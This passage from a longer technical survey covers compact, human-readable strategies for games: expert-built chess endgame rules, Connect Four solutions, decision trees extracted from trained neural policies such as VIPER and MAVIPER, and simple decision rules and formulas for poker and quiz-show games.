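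Shapiro had no database for this ending at first, so the examples came from people. After about four weeks of work and 101 examples, the rule misclassified 1,918 positions, or 0.9%. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, then looked for new examples that it got wrong. He spent another six weeks on this but missed 15 errors, which were found only when Shapiro had a database to check against. Shapiro corrected them in under two hours.

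Shapiro also estimated how much the expert's division of the problem had contributed. White wins 62% of the positions, and someone who knows only this has 0.959 bits of uncertainty about each result (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The structured rule, which needed 61 training examples, removes all of this uncertainty. Shapiro gave ID3 the same examples and attributes without the structure, and the resulting 66 trees removed 0.151 bits on average. He concluded that the structure provided about 84% of the rule's classifying power, though he noted that ID3 may cope badly with many attributes at once. With 175 examples, ID3 could learn a fully correct tree without the structure. Such trees took about 15% less computation to run, but Shapiro rated them hard for people to understand.

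A correct answer can also come with the wrong explanation. The experts had included a question about whether White was already checkmated, but ID3 left it out because other questions happened to give the right result. The program could print the reasons for its verdicts, and for a checkmate it would have printed a reason that no chess player would give.

A player can use Shapiro's trees to check whether a position is won, but not to find out how to win it. A player who only avoids spoiling a won position may repeat moves without making progress. Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko later worked on strategies that read more like a textbook, including one for checkmating with a bishop and knight. An expert explained individual positions that the learning program had got wrong, and the program had to take each explanation into account. The strategy was an ordered list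 of goals, which gives a player something to aim for on each move.

### Allis's rules for Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. *Infinite Connect Four* (Hamkins, 2025) gives the result of each opening move. The first player wins by starting in the centre column, draws by starting in either column next to it, and loses by starting anywhere else.

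James Allen announced a weak solution of Connect Four on 1 October 1988, and Allis announced his own 15 days later, according to *John's Connect Four Playground* by the computer scientist John Tromp. Tromp later solved the game strongly by working out the result of every position eight plies in, which took about 40,000 hours of computing.

Allis (1988), in *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, used nine rules and proved each one correct. The simplest is *Claimeven*, under which Black, the second player, always plays directly on top of White's last disc. Since each column has an even number of squares, Black always has room to reply and gets every square in rows 2, 4 and 6. But if Black did this in every column, White would get the whole bottom row and win.

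On a board with six columns and any even number of rows, a small change solves this problem:

- In columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, Black plays on top of White's disc.
- The first time White plays in column 3 or 4, Black plays in the other one. After that, Black plays on top of White's disc in these columns too, or in the other middle column if there is no room.

Black then has every even-row square in the outer columns and at least one of the two middle squares in every odd row. Any horizontal or diagonal line of four crosses both middle columns. A horizontal line therefore includes one of Black's middle squares if it is in an odd row, and one of Black's outer squares if it is in an even row. A diagonal line includes two outer squares, one of which is always in an even row and so belongs to Black. White can't make a vertical four either, because Black's replies never leave White more than two discs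 in a row in any column. These two instructions therefore guarantee Black at least a draw, and a reader can check the proof without a computer.

With seven columns, Black has no such rule because White wins by starting in the centre. White's win can depend on *zugzwang*, where a player has to make a move that hurts their own position. Suppose six columns are full and the last one is empty. The full columns hold 36 discs, so it is White's turn, and White will get squares 1, 3 and 5 of the last column. Black has to play on square 4, which lets White play on square 5. If that completes a line of four, White wins with the 41st disc of the game, which is when Hamkins says White wins against the best defence.

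Allis put his rules into a program called VICTOR. According to RustRepo's *VICTOR*, a modern version of the program, each rule guarantees a player certain squares. The program checks whether those squares block every line of four that the opponent could still make. The empty board has 69 possible lines. The rules alone solved the smaller boards Allis tried, but the standard board also required a long computer search. To play in real time, VICTOR used a database of about half a million positions.

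### WeakC4

A programmer who goes by 2swap has since built a much smaller weak solution, WeakC4. It guarantees a win for the first player with about 150 kilobytes of data, according to Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search*, an AI-written summary of the project. It works in two stages:

1. The first player starts in the centre and follows a small opening tree, which contains one answer to each move the opponent can make.
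2. Every branch of the tree ends in a position that the first player can win by following a fixed set of priority rules. The player no longer has to look ahead, and simply makes the highest-priority move available.

A priority list for such a position might begin with completing a line of four, then blocking the opponent's, then playing on top of the opponent's last disc. Choosing a move takes time proportional to the number of squares on the board.

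2swap found the rules for these final positions with a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes candidate sets of rules and keeps the ones that do better. A winning set is difficult to find but fairly easy to check. Since the rules determine all of the first player's moves, a program only has to try every possible reply and confirm that each line of play ends in a win.

A strong solution takes up 14 terabytes, or 350 gigabytes compressed, so WeakC4 is about 90 million times smaller than the uncompressed version. But this comparison leaves out the computation done during play. In the Hacker News discussion of marvinborner's post *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, Tromp pointed out that his table of positions after eight plies takes only 12 kilobytes. With that table, a computer can find the best move in any position within seconds. Tromp's method needs less data than WeakC4 and covers more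 positions, but a person couldn't do the search it requires.

Tromp also disputed that WeakC4 was fundamentally different from Allis's solution. In his view, 2swap had generalised and streamlined Allis's rules and chosen winning moves that keep the tree small.

WeakC4 is still a lot for a person to learn, since its 150 kilobytes are about as much data as 25,000 words of plain English. 2swap used flash cards to memorise the final positions, and one commenter on Hacker News was disappointed that there wasn't more intuition or guidance that people could remember. Allis's two instructions for six columns come with an explanation of why they work, whereas a rule from a genetic algorithm may have no explanation beyond having passed every test.

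### Choosing the simplest way to win

WeakC4 can be so small because a player with several winning moves is free to pick the one that makes the rest of the game easiest to describe. Let N(p) be the number of entries that the opening tree needs from position p onwards:

- If simple rules win from p, N(p) = 1.
- If it is the player's turn, N(p) = 1 + the smallest N among the positions that the winning moves lead to.
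- If it is the opponent's turn, N(p) = 1 + the sum of N over all the opponent's moves.

The tree includes only the smallest branch at each of the player's turns, but every branch at each of the opponent's. It can be smaller still, because different move orders can lead to the same position. A slow win can be better than a quick one if it reaches a position with simple rules sooner.

A program trained to copy a solver that always picks the fastest win can't choose a slower win without lowering its fidelity to the solver. Shapiro avoided this problem by training on results rather than moves, but his trees had to be correct for every position in the ending. WeakC4 only has to cover positions that can arise while the first player follows it. It doesn't help if that player makes a mistake or starts in another column.

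Other games haven't produced rules this compact. The weak solution of checkers relies on a database of trillions of endgame positions with up to ten pieces, and only machines can play the game perfectly. The University of Alberta publishes proofs for Hex on a 7 × 7 board, and the proof for a single opening move has 80,688 nodes and took nine and a half hours to compute. In chess, Shapiro suspected that experts can put a smaller share of their skill into words as the problem gets more complex.

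This is probably partly because Connect Four discs never move and each column fills from the bottom, so a player can secure a square without watching the rest of the board. In chess and checkers, a distant piece can move in and disrupt the plan. Still, a long proof doesn't rule out a shorter one, and experts working with ID3 produced a complete set of rules for the rook ending.

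## Decision trees copied from trained policies

Shapiro could check his chess trees against a database of correct answers. Most games are too large for such a database, but researchers often have a trained neural network that plays them well. They can use the network as a *teacher* that supplies an action for any situation. A program then grows a decision tree that picks the same actions.

Most experiments of this kind involve a single player in a *Markov decision process*, a model made up of situations, actions, rewards, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. An opponent that always follows the same policy counts as part of the model.

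### How a tree grows

Suppose a video game character runs to the right and can jump to collect coins or cross gaps. A program records 100 situations from the teacher's play:

| Situation | Number | Teacher's action |
|---|---|---|
| Coin overhead, no gap | 30 | jump |
| Gap ahead, no coin | 10 | jump |
| Neither | 60 | run |

To grow a tree, the program tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates the jumps from the runs. A common measure of separation is *Gini impurity*, which Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, write as

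impurity = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of situations in a group that have action k. This is the chance that two situations drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different actions. The full record has an impurity of 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Asking about coins splits it into 30 jumps and a mixed group of 70, with an average impurity of 0.17. Asking about gaps leaves an average of 0.40, so the program asks about coins first.

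The program then repeats the search within each group until all the actions in a group match or the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf gets the most common action in its group. If an input is a number, such as speed, the program also tries different cut-offs.

With only one question, the tree in this example would jump for coins and otherwise run. It would agree with the teacher in 90 of the 100 situations but fall into every gap. Adding a second question, about gaps, makes it agree in all 100.

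### Why recorded play is not enough

A tree that makes few mistakes on the teacher's recorded decisions can still play badly. One wrong action may lead to a situation that the teacher never visited. The tree has no training examples from there, so it is likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can build up. Suppose a game has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations from the teacher's play. Its total penalty can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε, because there are T chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. In a game of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, the extra penalty can reach 10, although a copy that stayed on the teacher's path would average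 only 0.1 mistakes per game.

More recordings don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart around a floating race track by copying a person. Extra laps didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program trained the same way often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings didn't show what to do right next to one.

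Their remedy, DAGGER (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the copy choose where it goes but takes the correct actions from the teacher:

1. The teacher plays, and the program trains a first copy on the record.
2. The copy plays, and the program records every situation it reaches.
3. The teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new copy on the whole collection.
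5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the program returns the copy that did best in validation.

In the early rounds, the teacher can also make some of the moves, so that a poor copy doesn't fill the collection with useless situations. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. In the Mario game, the copies reached an average distance of about 3,000 on stages around 4,200 long.

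DAGGER also has a better guarantee. Suppose the copy has an error rate of ε in the situations its own play reaches, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss if the teacher takes over afterwards. The copy's total loss then exceeds the teacher's by at most uTε. If u is 3 in the example above, this bound is 0.3 instead of 10. But u can be as large as T in games where a player can't recover from a single mistake.

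### VIPER

DAGGER gives all mistakes equal weight, but a tree of limited size has to get some situations wrong, so it matters which ones. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a version of DAGGER that also uses the teacher's estimates of how much each action is worth. V(s) is the expected payoff if the teacher plays on from situation s, and Q(s, a), as in the local value gap, is the expected payoff if the player takes action a first and the teacher plays on from there. Bastani and colleagues show that a copy's value loss is the expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the situations reached in the copy's own play, where a is the action the copy takes in s.

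While it is collecting examples, the program doesn't yet know which mistakes the next tree will make. It therefore weights each situation by the worst possible mistake:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Each round of VIPER then works like this:

1. The current tree plays a number of games (the teacher plays in the first round).
2. The teacher supplies the right action for every situation reached, and the program adds these to the collection.
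3. The program draws a new sample from the collection, in which a situation's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.
4. It grows a new tree on this sample in the usual way.

After the last round, the program keeps the tree that does best in validation.

In the running game, suppose the player loses 1 point for missing a coin or jumping needlessly and 20 for falling into a gap. The coin situations then have a total weight of 30, the gap situations 200, and the rest 60. Asking about coins now leaves an average impurity of 0.32, barely below the starting value of 0.33. Asking about gaps leaves 0.14, so it becomes the first question. A tree with only the gap question agrees with the teacher in 70 of the 100 situations, compared with 90 for a tree with only the coin question, but its mistakes lose 30 points instead of 200.

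Bastani and colleagues prove that agreement can mislead by much more than this. In their example, a player starts in the middle of a corridor. The best prize is just off the corridor, one step before the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. The teacher walks left and turns off for the best prize. A policy that always goes left matches the teacher in every situation but one, but it misses the turn and wins nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, yet wins nearly as much as the teacher does.

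However, these weights work poorly for mixed strategies. Suppose player 2 holds the queen in Kuhn poker and faces a bet from an equilibrium player who sometimes bluffs. Folding and calling are worth the same, so the weight is zero and VIPER would never sample the situation. Trees for poker need to copy the probabilities themselves.

### Tree sizes and scores

The results from 2018 were strong for simple control tasks:

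| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (keep a pole upright on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (make a simulated two-legged robot run) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. The cart-pole tree has a single question and two actions. In Atari Pong, plain DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. The Pong tree was helped by receiving the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, while its teacher worked from images. Its opponent played a fixed policy, so the perfect score shows no value loss but doesn't measure how exploitable the tree is.

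Nobody can take in a tree of 769 nodes at a glance. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because they are much easier than networks for a computer to check formally. For human readers, a large tree needs *pruning*, which means replacing branches with single leaves.

Ringer and Tokic count how often play passes through each node and remove the least visited ones first. Some rarely visited nodes are essential, so the program replays the task after each cut and undoes the cut if the score has fallen too far. In cart-pole, this shrank a tree to six leaves without lowering its score. In a spacecraft-landing task, the tree with 1,024 leaves achieved 90% of the teacher's score. The score fell to 52% at 116 leaves but rose to 78% at 32. Scores varied a lot between landings, so part of this rise may be noise, but smaller trees evidently don't always perform worse.

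Pruning a decision tree can't restore behavior that the tree failed to copy from the trained policy. On two simulated walking robots, Ringer and Tokic's unpruned trees earned only 56% and 46% of the trained policy's score, even with up to 1,024 leaves.

### The best small tree may not resemble the teacher

A good teacher may rely on distinctions that a small tree can't make. Vos and Verwer (2023) show this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* with a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake, a 12 × 12 grid with holes, and often slips sideways. The optimal policy often takes the player through the right-hand part of the lake. VIPER's tree, limited to three questions in a row, used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. But a player following the tree never reached that part, and the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.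 A tree that Vos and Verwer optimised directly avoided those holes.

To find such trees, they use *integer programming*, a form of linear programming in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Those unknowns determine which question each node asks and which action each leaf gives. Another set, x(s, a), measures how often the player takes action a in situation s, with later steps counting slightly less. The solver maximises

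Σₛ Σₐ x(s, a) × R(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the average reward, subject to

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σₛ′ Σₐ P(s | s′, a) × x(s′, a)

for every situation s. Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s, and γ is the discount for each later step (0.99 in the experiments). The constraint means that the player leaves each situation as often as it arrives there. A further constraint sets x(s, a) to zero unless the tree picks a in s. While it searches, the solver also keeps an upper limit on what any tree of this size could earn. Once its best tree reaches that limit, the tree is provably optimal.

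Vos and Verwer compared the two methods on 13 small problems, with trees of depth 3. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to the best policy of any size. Five of the results were:

| Problem | Situations | VIPER | Optimised for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Exclusive-or | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inventory management | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
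| Tic-tac-toe against random play | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The optimised tree did at least as well as VIPER's on 11 of the 13 problems, and on 8 it came close to the best policy of any size. In a navigation task, a tree with seven questions performed as well as the optimal policy, while a tree that copied that policy exactly needed 68.

VIPER fails on the exclusive-or problem for a different reason. The right action there depends on whether exactly one of two coordinates is high. Splitting on either coordinate alone leaves an even mix of actions in both groups, so impurity doesn't fall, and a program that picks one split at a time has no basis for choosing a useful first split. The integer program avoids this by choosing all the splits together.

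The direct optimisation solver proved its tree optimal for only 7 of the 13 problems within two hours, and it did worse than VIPER on tic-tac-toe, the largest problem. The solver also needs a complete list of situations and transition probabilities, while VIPER can work with a simulator.

### Training a tree without a teacher

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, train a decision tree with ordinary reinforcement learning by adding actions that test the state. Suppose a car is on a road 50 units long. At first, the policy's input is only the range of possible positions, 0 to 50. The policy can test whether the position is above 25, and if it is, the range narrows to 25 to 50. It can then run another test or choose a lane, after which the range resets. Because the policy receives only these ranges, never the exact position, it is equivalent to a decision tree even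 while a neural network computes it. To extract the tree, a program gives the network the full range, records the first test it selects, and follows both outcomes in the same way until every branch ends in a choice of lane. Each test carries a small penalty, which favours short trees.

Topin and colleagues tested this on a three-lane road with potholes in two lanes. The third lane is safe but gives 10% less reward. When VIPER was limited to a shallow tree, the tree was still trained to copy a teacher that dodged every pothole, and it hit many of them. The directly trained tree stayed in the safe lane when it was too shallow to dodge potholes. In a production task where some items require others, both methods got the same reward, but the directly trained trees had an average depth of about 4, compared with nearly 6 for VIPER's.

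These were very simple tasks. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that the extra actions make learning harder and that the method scales poorly. Their own method, SYMPOL, adjusts the tree directly by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. This normally fails because a tiny change to a question usually changes no answers, and so doesn't show which direction is better. SYMPOL uses strict yes-or-no questions during play but treats them as gradual when it calculates how to adjust them. A change to the top question can redirect every situation below it, so SYMPOL keeps learning stable by collecting longer stretches of play as training goes on.

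The resulting trees have about 50 nodes on average and scored about as well as neural networks in most of the tasks Marton and colleagues tried. The dissertation *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes this work and describes it as training "without information loss". The phrase means that people read and use the same tree that was trained, though a small tree can still perform worse than a large network.

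*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to search for optimal trees. The program first computes the best policy of any size, then uses a logic solver to check whether a tree of the required depth can express it. If not, the program divides the possible trees into smaller sets and repeats the process, discarding any set that can't beat the best tree so far. In a maze with slippery floors, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. In a model with 1.5 million situations, the program cut an existing tree from 236 questions to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance.

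They also found problems in which some optimal policy fits into a tree of depth 2, but the one a standard solver returns doesn't fit into depth 5. A program that copies the solver's policy can't find the smaller tree. The same difficulty arises in Kuhn poker, where player 1 has many equilibrium strategies.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) alternates between computing how much every situation is worth under the current tree and finding the best new tree, assuming those values stay the same. This lets the program treat the situations separately and share the work among many processors. In one-hour tests on nine problems, SPOT beat Vos and Verwer's method on five and did worse on four. It did much better on some of the larger problems when it started from a tree that the older method had found in five minutes. On a model of the FireWire communication protocol, for example,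 this start raised SPOT's score from −0.01 to 0.64, while the older method reached 0.05 in an hour.

### Trees for several agents

With several agents, the right action for one depends on what the others do. A tree copied from one agent's network may work well alongside the other agents' networks but badly once its teammates also use trees. For instance, if two guards each copy a network that usually watches the front door and relies on its partner to cover the back, both may watch the front and leave the back uncovered.

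Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared two ways to extend VIPER to games with several agents. The simpler one, IVIPER, copies each agent separately while the others keep using their networks. MAVIPER trains a team's trees together. All the trees play at once during data collection, and the method weights each situation to account for the possibility that other agents may not act as their networks would.

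The trees also grow in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level, the program estimates what each agent's finished tree would do in every recorded situation. It drops situations in which more than one agent would probably choose wrongly, because getting one agent's action right helps little if its teammates fail. It then chooses the new question using the remaining situations.

Milani and colleagues tested the methods in three simulated worlds:

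- In *physical deception*, two defenders guard two targets, only one of which is real. The adversary doesn't know which. The defenders succeed if they cover both targets at once, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the real one.
- In *cooperative navigation*, three agents have to spread out over three targets without colliding.
- In *predator-prey*, two slow predators chase two faster prey around obstacles.

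When one agent switched to a MAVIPER tree of depth 6, its team kept more than 75% of its original performance in every world. MAVIPER's advantage over IVIPER was clearest when whole teams switched. Its defenders did better in physical deception, and its agents did better at every tested depth in cooperative navigation. In predator-prey, the two methods often performed about equally.

Milani and colleagues also tested whether the trees worked only against familiar opponents. They matched teams using trees of depth 4 against five kinds of opponent, four using trees and one using the original networks. The table gives the average results, where "plain copies" are trees trained only on recordings of the teachers.

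| Team | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Plain copies | Original networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: success rate | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Adversary: success rate | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Predators: catches per game | 2.51 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 3.90 |
| Prey: times caught per game (lower is better) | 1.76 | 2.16 | 2.36 | 1.11 |

MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 76% to 79% of the time whichever adversary they faced. In their trees, one defender mostly used its position relative to the first target and the other its position relative to the second, which explains this result. Both IVIPER defenders mostly used information about the real target, which left the decoy unguarded and could also reveal which target was real.

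The adversary has no teammate to coordinate with, so joint training made no difference to it. All the tree adversaries succeeded less than half the time, which is no better than guessing between two targets. The network adversary succeeded up to 77% of the time against some defenders, presumably by using clues in their movements that a depth-4 tree couldn't.

All these opponents played fixed policies, so Milani and colleagues also trained new networks to beat each team in physical deception. At every tree depth, the new networks gained least against MAVIPER's defenders. But the paper measured gains relative to what the previous opponent had earned, so the figures aren't comparable with exploitability as defined for poker.

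## Readable rules for poker and other games with hidden information

A chess player can choose a move from the position alone, but the right way to play a poker hand also depends on what other hands the player might be holding. A player's *range* is the set of hands they could hold at a given moment, with the probability of each. A readable rule for poker has to account for the range, and it usually has to include some randomness.

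### Why a single hand is not enough

Ganzfried and Yusuf show the effect of the range in their ten-card game. The pot holds 1, player 1 can bet up to 3, and player 2 can only call or fold. Suppose player 1 is equally likely to get the 10 or the 1, and player 2 always gets the 5. At equilibrium, player 1 always bets 3 with the 10 and bluffs by betting 3 with the 1 three-quarters of the time.

That frequency makes player 2 indifferent between calling and folding. A call wins 4 (the pot plus the bet) against a bluff and loses 3 against the 10, so calling breaks even when player 1 makes three bluffs for every four bets with the 10. Now suppose player 1 gets the 10 only one time in three. The 1 is then twice as common as the 10, so player 1 should bluff with it half as often, or three times in eight. The right bluffing frequency with the 1 therefore depends on how often player 1 would have held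 the 10, even if the pot, the bet and the opponent stay the same.

A tree built with every hand as a separate example can easily leave out this link. In games with several betting rounds, the link also extends across rounds, because a player's earlier choices with each hand determine their range later on. Changing one leaf of a tree can make the frequencies in other leaves wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that the best play in one part of a game can depend even on strategies in parts that play never reaches.

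Randomness is a separate obstacle. Rounding it away can remove all the bluffs, as it did in the king-only rule for Kuhn poker. It is also hard to explain why a player should bet 75% of the time, because if betting won more on average, the player should always bet. A player may also bet a weak hand and check a stronger one, because some of the bets need to be bluffs and the stronger hand can win without betting.

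People's own explanations rarely cover this. Wang and colleagues trained an open language model on discussions from the poker forum Two Plus Two. The model used terms such as "range" and "bluff" fluently, but its output was mostly stories about single hands, and it didn't reliably apply the concepts.

### Rules learned from many small games

Ganzfried and Yusuf dealt with range dependence by making the ranges an input. They described the ranges in each of their 100,000 solved games with 20 numbers, the probabilities that each player's card is at most 1, at most 2 and so on up to 10. In most versions they also split each game into ten examples, one for each card player 1 might hold.

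They compared the predicted bet with the equilibrium bet using the *earth mover's distance*, which treats probabilities as piles of earth and measures how much has to move and how far. If the equilibrium always bets 1.0 and the tree always bets 0.9, the distance is 1/30, because all the probability must move one of the 30 steps between 0 and 3. If the tree bets 3 where the equilibrium checks, the distance is 1. The L1 distance would be 2 in both cases. But a small distance can still be costly in poker, because a player who bets 1.0 with strong hands and 0.9 with bluffs has a tiny error for each hand and reveals every bluff.

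From a tree of depth 4, Ganzfried and Yusuf derived two rules for player 1:

- *80-20 Rule*: with a hand that beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's hands, check or make an extremely small bet.
- *All-In Rule*: with a hand that beats 95% of the opponent's hands, bet everything, provided that at least 10% of the opponent's hands are strong.

Their solution for equally likely deals, described earlier, provides a check on these rules. The 80-20 Rule covers cards 3 to 8 and mostly fits, although the equilibrium bet of 0.3 with card 8 isn't extremely small in a pot of 1. The All-In Rule applies only to card 10 and fits less well, because the equilibrium bet with that card is 1.8 rather than 3. An opponent who knows the rule can fold to every bet of 3, so player 1 never wins more than the pot with the best card. In equilibrium, player 1 prevents this by also betting 1.8 as a bluff with card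 1, but neither rule mentions bluffing.

The test errors are hard to interpret. *Learning Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2017), a workshop paper on the same game, reports an earth mover's distance of less than one ten-millionth for its best tree, which would be almost perfect, but an R² of only 0.20. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. Because the tree predicts so little of the variation, the tiny distance is weak evidence of accuracy.

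That tree had up to 12 questions in a row, too many to memorise. The workshop paper therefore also describes a method closer to how people study poker. A program picked five representative games from the database, and a tree with four questions determined which of the five solutions to use in a new game. In one of the five games, the opponent has the top card less than 1% of the time, and player 1 bets the full 3.0 with it. In another, the opponent has it 22% of the time and, as one would expect, player 1 bets less, only 1.3.

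This much simpler method had an average distance of 0.142, equivalent to moving every bet by about 0.43 in a pot of 1. Its score on the other measure was −1.03, worse than guessing the average. Ganzfried and Yusuf left exploitability for later work. They expected trees that predict the whole range at once to be less exploitable, even though trees that predicted each card separately had lower errors.

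### One formula for calling a bet

Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, looked for a single formula for how often to call. They started from one that poker players already use, the *minimum defense frequency*. If the pot is P and the bet is b, a bluff wins P when the opponent folds and loses b when the opponent calls. Bluffing with the weakest hands breaks even if the opponent calls with probability

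MDF = P / (P + b)

For a bet the size of the pot, this is 1/2. If the opponent calls less often, every bluff makes a profit.

But the formula ignores the ranges. If the player who bets always has the best card and the other always has the worst, the second player should never call. Ganzfried and Chiswick therefore added the *range advantage* (RA), which is the probability that the bettor has the better hand plus half the probability of a tie. They solved 100,000 random ten-card games for each of three bet sizes, fitted several formulas to the calling frequencies, and recommended

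calling frequency = min(MDF, MDF − RA/2 + 1/4)

For example, if the opponent bets the pot with a range advantage of 0.8, the player should call 35% of the time. The table compares this rule with simpler and more complex ones. The last column shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the root mean squared error.

| Rule | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| MDF alone | 0.0086 | 9.3 |
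| MDF − RA/2 + 1/4 | 0.0048 | 6.9 |
| The same, but never above MDF | 0.0032 | 5.7 |
| The same, but 1 − RA if RA is above 0.75 | 0.0024 | 4.9 |
| Quadratic formula with six coefficients | 0.0015 | 3.8 |

Ganzfried and Chiswick describe their rule as an improvement of over 60%, which is the reduction in squared error. The typical error falls by about 39%.

Taking the minimum helps partly because of how the solver chooses among equilibria. In some games, player 1 never bets at equilibrium, so player 2's response to a bet is off the equilibrium path. Player 2 can then call at any of the many frequencies that give player 1 no reason to start betting. The solver picks one arbitrarily, sometimes one above MDF, so a formula fitted to these cases is partly fitted to noise.

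The rule still fails in the extreme case that motivated it. If the opponent bets the pot with a range advantage of 1, the formula has the player call 25% of the time with hands that can never win. The version with an extra case for range advantages above 0.75 correctly gives 0, but Ganzfried and Chiswick considered it two rules rather than one. Random card distributions probably seldom produce such lopsided games, so the mistake barely affects the average error. It would matter more to someone who often faces much stronger ranges.

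The formula also doesn't specify which hands to call with. The natural reading is to call with the strongest 35%, but a player who called with the weakest 35% would also match the frequency and would lose a lot of money. Nor does the formula cover weak hands that are worth a call because they may improve, since players in this model see no further cards.

### Decision lists for games with changing numbers

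The same idea works for games in which the payoffs or the size of the deck vary. In *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, Ganzfried (2021) proposes a *parametric decision list*, a cheat sheet that pairs conditions on these values with strategies. The player reads the conditions in order and uses the strategy for the first one that holds. A strategy can include probabilities that the player calculates from the same values.

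For any game with two players and two actions each, four checks and a formula give an exact equilibrium. Each check tests whether one of the four pairs of actions is an equilibrium. If none is, both players choose at random between their actions, with probabilities given by the formula. Ganzfried compared this method with memorising the solutions to a set of zero-sum games and using the solution to the closest one. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the average exploitability of memorising was 0.013 for two games, rose to 0.159 for 20, and was still 0.008 for 100,000. The closest game isn't always a good guide because games with similar payoffs can have quite different equilibria.

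Another list covers a simplified version of the final round of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Player 1 has 5 points and player 2 has 3. Each secretly wagers a whole number of points on a question, and the higher total wins. If p₁ and p₂ are their chances of answering correctly, the list for player 1 is:

1. If p₁ or p₂ is 0, wager 0.
2. Otherwise, if p₁ is 1 or p₂ is at least 1/2, wager 2.
3. Otherwise, wager 1 with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − 2p₂) / (1 − p₁ + p₁p₂), and wager 2 the rest of the time.

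A wager of 2 is enough because a correct answer then gives player 1 a total of 7, while player 2 can reach at most 6. If p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 1/4, player 1 should wager 1 point 40% of the time.

Ganzfried also gives an equilibrium for Kuhn poker with any number of cards. With ten cards, for instance, player 2 plays as follows:

| Situation | Always | Half the time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a bet | 5 to 10 | – | 1 to 4 |
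| Bet after a check | 1 and 7 to 10 | 2 and 6 | 3 to 5 |

Player 2 randomises only with the two cards on the boundaries between betting and checking. Player 2 always bets the other low and high cards, which keeps bluffs and strong bets in proportion. As the deck grows, the boundary cards matter less, and in the limit neither player needs to randomise. Player 1 then opens by betting with the best third and the worst ninth of all hands. Ganzfried checked the solution numerically for every deck from 3 to 500 cards but didn't prove it. The exact rule is hard to remember for decks with an even number of cards, because player 1's probability for one boundary card also depends on the remainder when the number of cards is divided by 18.

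A list can be short and still hard to use. Ganzfried's example from the quiz show *Weakest Link* has a single condition. Three contestants remain, and each votes to eliminate another. Let p₁ and p₂ be your chances of beating opponents 1 and 2 in the final, where opponent 1 is weaker, and let y₁ and y₂ be the probabilities that they vote against you. After some rearranging, Ganzfried's condition for voting against the weaker opponent is

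y₁(1 − y₂)(2p₂ − p₁) ≥ y₂(1 − y₁)(2p₁ − p₂)

This is tiny by the usual measures of size, but a contestant would need to make four estimates and do some quick arithmetic on camera.

### Sorting hands into readable groups

A real deck has far too many hands to list, so both solvers and people group them. Before any shared cards appear, a player can have 1,326 two-card hands, but only 169 kinds when hands are grouped by their ranks and whether their suits match. These kinds fit on a 13 × 13 chart that players can study, and the grouping loses nothing that matters to strategy at that point.

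Later rounds need coarser groups. Solvers usually form these groups, called *buckets*, by clustering hands with similar chances of winning, as Li and Huang's program did. Buckets save memory but don't mean much to a reader. Bucket 9,000 out of 10,000 isn't necessarily stronger than bucket 8,000, so a question such as "is the bucket number above 8,500?" makes no sense in a tree.

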